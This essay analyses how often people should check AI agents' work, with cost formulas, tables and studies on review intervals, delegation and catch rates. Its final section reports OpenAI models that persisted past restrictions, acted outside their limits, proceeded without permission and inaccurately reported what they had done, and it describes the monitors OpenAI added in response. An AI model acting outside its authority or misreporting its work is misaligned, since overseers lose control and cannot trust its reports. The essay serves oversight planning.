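If someone reviews each day's share and has the agent repeat it when it is wrong, each share takes 1.25 attempts on average. The agent then finishes the job in 6.25 day-runs, where a day-run is one attempt at a day's worth of human work. If the reviewer looks only at the finished job and restarts it from the beginning after a failure, the agent needs more than twice as much work:

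| | Review every day | Review after five days |
|---|---|---|
| Agent work until the job is right | 6.25 day-runs | 15.3 day-runs |
| Number of reviews | 6.25 | 3.1 |

To complete five days of unreviewed work successfully 80% of the time, the agent would have to get each day's work right almost 96% of the time. That requires a time horizon five times as long, which would take more than eight months to reach at the recent pace of progress.

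Daily review takes more of the reviewer's time, though. If a day-run costs $40 and a reviewer costs $50 an hour, reviewing only after five days is cheaper when each review takes more than two and a quarter hours. This assumes that a review takes the same time however much work it covers.

### How the best interval grows with the horizon

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derived a formula for this trade-off. It adapts an old rule about how often a computer should save a long calculation in case it crashes. For a job of n days that someone reviews every k days, the expected cost in day-runs is:

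cost = (n / k) × (k + c) × (1 − ε)^(−k)

Here ε is the chance that the agent gets a day's work wrong, and c is the cost of one review in day-runs. The job has n / k segments, each attempt at a segment costs k + c, and the last factor is the average number of attempts per segment. When errors are rare and reviews are cheap, the cheapest interval between reviews is about √(c / ε) days. The table uses the exact solution and the prices above.

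| 50% horizon | 15-minute review | One-hour review | Four-hour review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 hours | 1.0 days | 1.8 days | 2.9 days |
| 50 hours | 1.5 days | 2.8 days | 4.6 days |
| 100 hours | 2.2 days | 4.1 days | 7.3 days |
| 200 hours | 3.2 days | 6.1 days | 11.1 days |

Because of the square root, the horizon has to grow almost fourfold before the best interval between check-ins doubles. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, that interval takes almost twice as long to double.

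A long interval between reviews doesn't necessarily mean the agent is reliable. With a 25-hour horizon and four-hour reviews, the most efficient policy is to leave the agent alone for almost three days at a time because reviews take so long, even though it would fail on nearly half of those segments.

The table also assumes that a review takes the same time however much work it covers. If reviewing five days of work takes five times as long as reviewing one, less frequent reviews save no review time, and the shortest interval is always best. Real reviews probably fall between these two cases, since a reviewer has to recall the project each time but also has more to read after a longer interval.

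Zhao and colleagues tested the formula on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 arithmetic steps, where each step used the result of the previous one. Astra got about 5% of the steps wrong. They predicted from separate trials that checking every 4, 8 or 16 steps would minimize total work if a check took as much work as 1, 4 or 16 steps respectively, and the measurements agreed. But a program did the checking without error, so the test supports the formula's math more than its application to real projects.

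### When failures are not independent

The calculation assumes that the chance of failure is the same every day, that a repeated attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, and that the reviewer catches every failure.

An agent that corrects itself needs fewer check-ins. If it repaired half of its failed days without help or extra work, its daily success rate would rise to 90%, and it would complete five unreviewed days in a row 59% of the time. Daily review would then save about three day-runs instead of nine.

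Agents often seem to miss chances to correct their mistakes. In 72% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. This suggests that a person who had read the log partway through could often have stopped the run. The sample can't be used to estimate how often agents repair their mistakes, because it includes only failed runs, and runs with successful repairs mostly wouldn't be among them.

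Repeating the work may not be enough. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. In those cases, a reviewer has to work out what should change, which takes longer than rejecting the result.

Repeated attempts at the same task also tend to have the same outcome. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an earlier result for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on customer-service tasks. The model succeeded on a single attempt 61% of the time and on eight out of eight attempts 25% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, it would have succeeded on all eight 2% of the time.

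In the extreme case, an agent might always complete four projects out of five and never complete the other one. Five days of unreviewed work would then succeed 80% of the time instead of 33%. Retrying each day would never complete the failing project, but a check after the first day would prevent four more wasted days.

Errors seem to cluster within a run. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) compared statistical models on logs from coding agents and on a set of benchmark runs. Models that accounted for recent incidents predicted new ones better than models that ignored them. The analysis is exploratory, but it supports checking again soon after a mistake and waiting longer when the work is going well.

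### How people review an agent's work

Long intervals between check-ins also make mistakes harder to find. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise real agents on jobs such as booking a trip or turning invoices into a spreadsheet. When the result looked wrong, people usually read through the steps from the beginning until they found the first error. They then told the agent what to change and waited while it redid the rest.

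The researchers built a model that schedules check-ins to minimise total time, and tested it with 48 people supervising simulated agents. Participants finished 13.5% sooner with the scheduled check-ins than with a single check at the end, and 39 of them preferred the scheduled check-ins. The tasks took minutes, so the experiment can't show how much time check-ins would save on work lasting days. The saving could well be larger, because there would be more work to search through and redo.

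In the smaller study, participants failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials. Two of these involved hotel bookings where it wasn't clear what counted as wrong. In the other three, which involved a cooking game, participants noticed that something had gone wrong but couldn't find the first mistake. They had seen the agent carry on and expected it to correct itself later.

### The cost of delegating a two-day task

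Suppose a manager delegates a task to an AI agent that would take a person 16 hours. The manager spends one hour specifying the work and two hours checking the result. The agent succeeds half the time, and the check catches 90% of failures and never rejects good work. After a rejection, the manager spends another hour revising the instructions, and the agent tries again.

Out of 100 attempts, 50 succeed. The check catches 45 of the 50 failures and misses five. The manager therefore accepts 55 results for 300 hours of work, or about 5.5 hours per accepted result. Five of the 55, or 9%, are undetected failures.

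If an undetected failure takes 100 hours to fix, the expected time per result is 5.5 + 9 = 14.5 hours, slightly less than the 16 hours a person would need. If it takes 200 hours, the total is almost 24 hours, and the person should do the task. The break-even point is about 116 hours. If 3% of the person's results also contained an undetected failure that took equally long to fix, the break-even point would rise to about 173 hours.

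The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Change to the example | Human time per accepted result | Undetected failures | Delegation pays if an undetected failure costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 hours | 9% | 116 hours |
| The agent succeeds 80% of the time | 3.7 hours | 2% | 506 hours |
| The check catches 99% of failures | 5.9 hours | 1% | 1,016 hours |
| The check catches 50% of failures | 4 hours | 33% | 36 hours |
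| The check takes six hours | 12.7 hours | 9% | 36 hours |
| Nobody checks | 1 hour | 50% | 30 hours |

At the recent pace, raising the success rate on two-day tasks from 50% to 80% would take between eight and nine months. For risky work, raising the share of mistakes that reviewers catch from 90% to 99% would help more. Adding a second reviewer could achieve this if the two reviewers missed mistakes independently of each other. Human time would rise to 9.9 hours per accepted result, and the break-even point would rise to 616 hours. If both reviewers missed the same kinds of mistake, the second review would take as much time but add little protection.

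Delegating without a check is best if an undetected failure would lose less than about 11 hours. If it would lose between 11 and 116 hours, delegating with a check is best, and above that it is best for the person to do the work. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) analyses a more general model and finds that small changes in ability can abruptly change which option is best. A forecaster might therefore see no unsupervised use of agents for some kind of work until shortly before it becomes common.

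The example assumes that another attempt has the same 50% chance of success. If the agent could never do half of the tasks, retrying until something passed the check would be dangerous, because each of those tasks would eventually produce a failure that passed, and half of accepted results would be wrong. It is safer for a person to do the task after the first rejection. That takes an average of 10.2 hours of human time per task and leaves undetected failures in 5% of tasks. The break-even point is still 116 hours.

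The 90% catch rate is the least certain number in the example. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), nearly all of its evidence on human oversight predates agents that do long tasks, and researchers have rarely tested whether findings about reviewing an AI's suggestions also apply to its actions. Two hours may be enough to test whether a refund feature works but not to discover that it corrupts one record in a thousand.

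### Why doubling the horizon doesn't double automation

A longer horizon should reduce how often people have to step in, but it may not reduce the total time they spend helping by as much. METR argues in its January note that even if an agent needs half as many interventions, it will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more work.

For example, suppose an agent needs an hour of help every two days, or ten hours in a month of 20 working days. If its horizon doubles and it needs help every four days, a person has to help only five times a month. That saves the person five hours if each session still takes an hour, two and a half hours if each takes an hour and a half, and nothing if each takes two hours.

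METR gives no measurements of this effect, so its size is unknown. To estimate it, researchers would have to record how long people spend prompting agents, waiting for them, checking their output and writing code by hand, for tasks of different lengths and agents with different time horizons. METR suggests collecting this data from screen recordings or programming tool logs. A count of interventions, such as OpenAI's, isn't enough without a record of how long they last.

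The supply of reviewers also limits automation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that people can't review more just because agents produce more. If each review takes two hours and a developer has four hours a day for reviews, the developer can check two results a day, however many agents are running. If the agents produce more than that, the developer has to leave some work unused, skim it or accept it unchecked.

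### Months of work and the missing colleagues

What a time horizon means becomes unclear for tasks that take people months, because most human projects of that length involve collaboration, which METR's tasks leave out. A doctoral student who spends three years on a thesis might have about 150 weekly meetings with a supervisor, as well as colleagues who answer questions and point out mistakes.

An agent with a "three-year horizon" might be able to produce a thesis with weekly meetings, or with no contact at all. In the first case, it would work for at most a week between check-ins, even though the task takes three years. METR acknowledges that its data can't show which interpretation is right.

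This ambiguity hardly matters for a two-day task, since people often work for two days without discussing the task with anyone, but it matters a lot for a forecast that extends the trend to a month or a year. An agent could match people on month-long projects and still need as much supervision as they do, which is more than most readers would expect of an AI that "independently" does a month's work.

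### Staying within authorised limits

An agent can also complete a task but be unsafe to leave alone because it did something unauthorised along the way. A success rate doesn't measure this if the scoring program checks only the result. METR counts attempts as failures when it detects that the agent broke a task's rules, but its tasks give agents few opportunities to harm anyone outside the test.

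OpenAI ran into this problem with an internal model that it had designed to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, describes unwanted behaviour that the company's existing evaluations had not caught and that appeared during limited internal use. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction. The new one often kept trying, and sometimes acted outside its limits. Its persistence helped it solve hard problems, but also gave it more opportunities to do things it shouldn't.

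OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new evaluations. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained the new model to retain them better. A new monitoring system checks the whole run, because a series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to an outcome nobody would approve. When it detects a possible problem, it can pause the run and alert the user. The agent's behaviour then triggers a check-in, so the user doesn't have to choose an interval in advance.

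When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and the company judged the actions they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks before the report. These results are encouraging, but they are the company's own assessment of a model that only its staff were using, under close monitoring.

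In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was meant to do complex tasks with less human assistance. In internal tests, it sometimes went ahead without asking for permission and did not always accurately report what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that it had also become better at finishing tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was still difficult to balance staying within scope against pushing through obstacles.

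A model can therefore become less suitable for unsupervised work even as its horizon grows. Inaccurate reports are a particular problem for delegation because a manager who relies on the agent's summary instead of inspecting the work will catch fewer failures. In the two-day example, a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 50% lowers the break-even point from 116 hours to 36, even though the agent succeeds as often as before.

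Longer runs also increase the risk if the agent's behaviour stays the same. If an agent has a 1% chance of overstepping its authority each day, the chance that it does so at least once is about 5% over five days and 18% over 20. Redoing the work may not undo the damage, since an agent can't take back an email the way it can discard faulty code. Wang and colleagues note that an agent restored to an earlier state can even repeat actions it has already taken, including payments.

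One way to limit this risk is to set check-ins by type of action instead of by time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares the cost of reviewing an action with the expected harm from leaving it unreviewed. If the harm exceeds the cost, a person should review every action. If it is smaller, some actions can go unreviewed, but usually not all, because errors spread between unreviewed actions. In one example, where the expected harm is about a third of the review cost, the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions.

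Companies already sell agents that work roughly this way. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents whose users define what they may do on their own, with a separate check before they act. Such an agent could run for months without anyone reviewing its routine work and still have to ask before it spends money. These agents will become able to "work for days without check-ins" at different times for different kinds of action, and time horizons can't be used to forecast a date for actions that always need approval.
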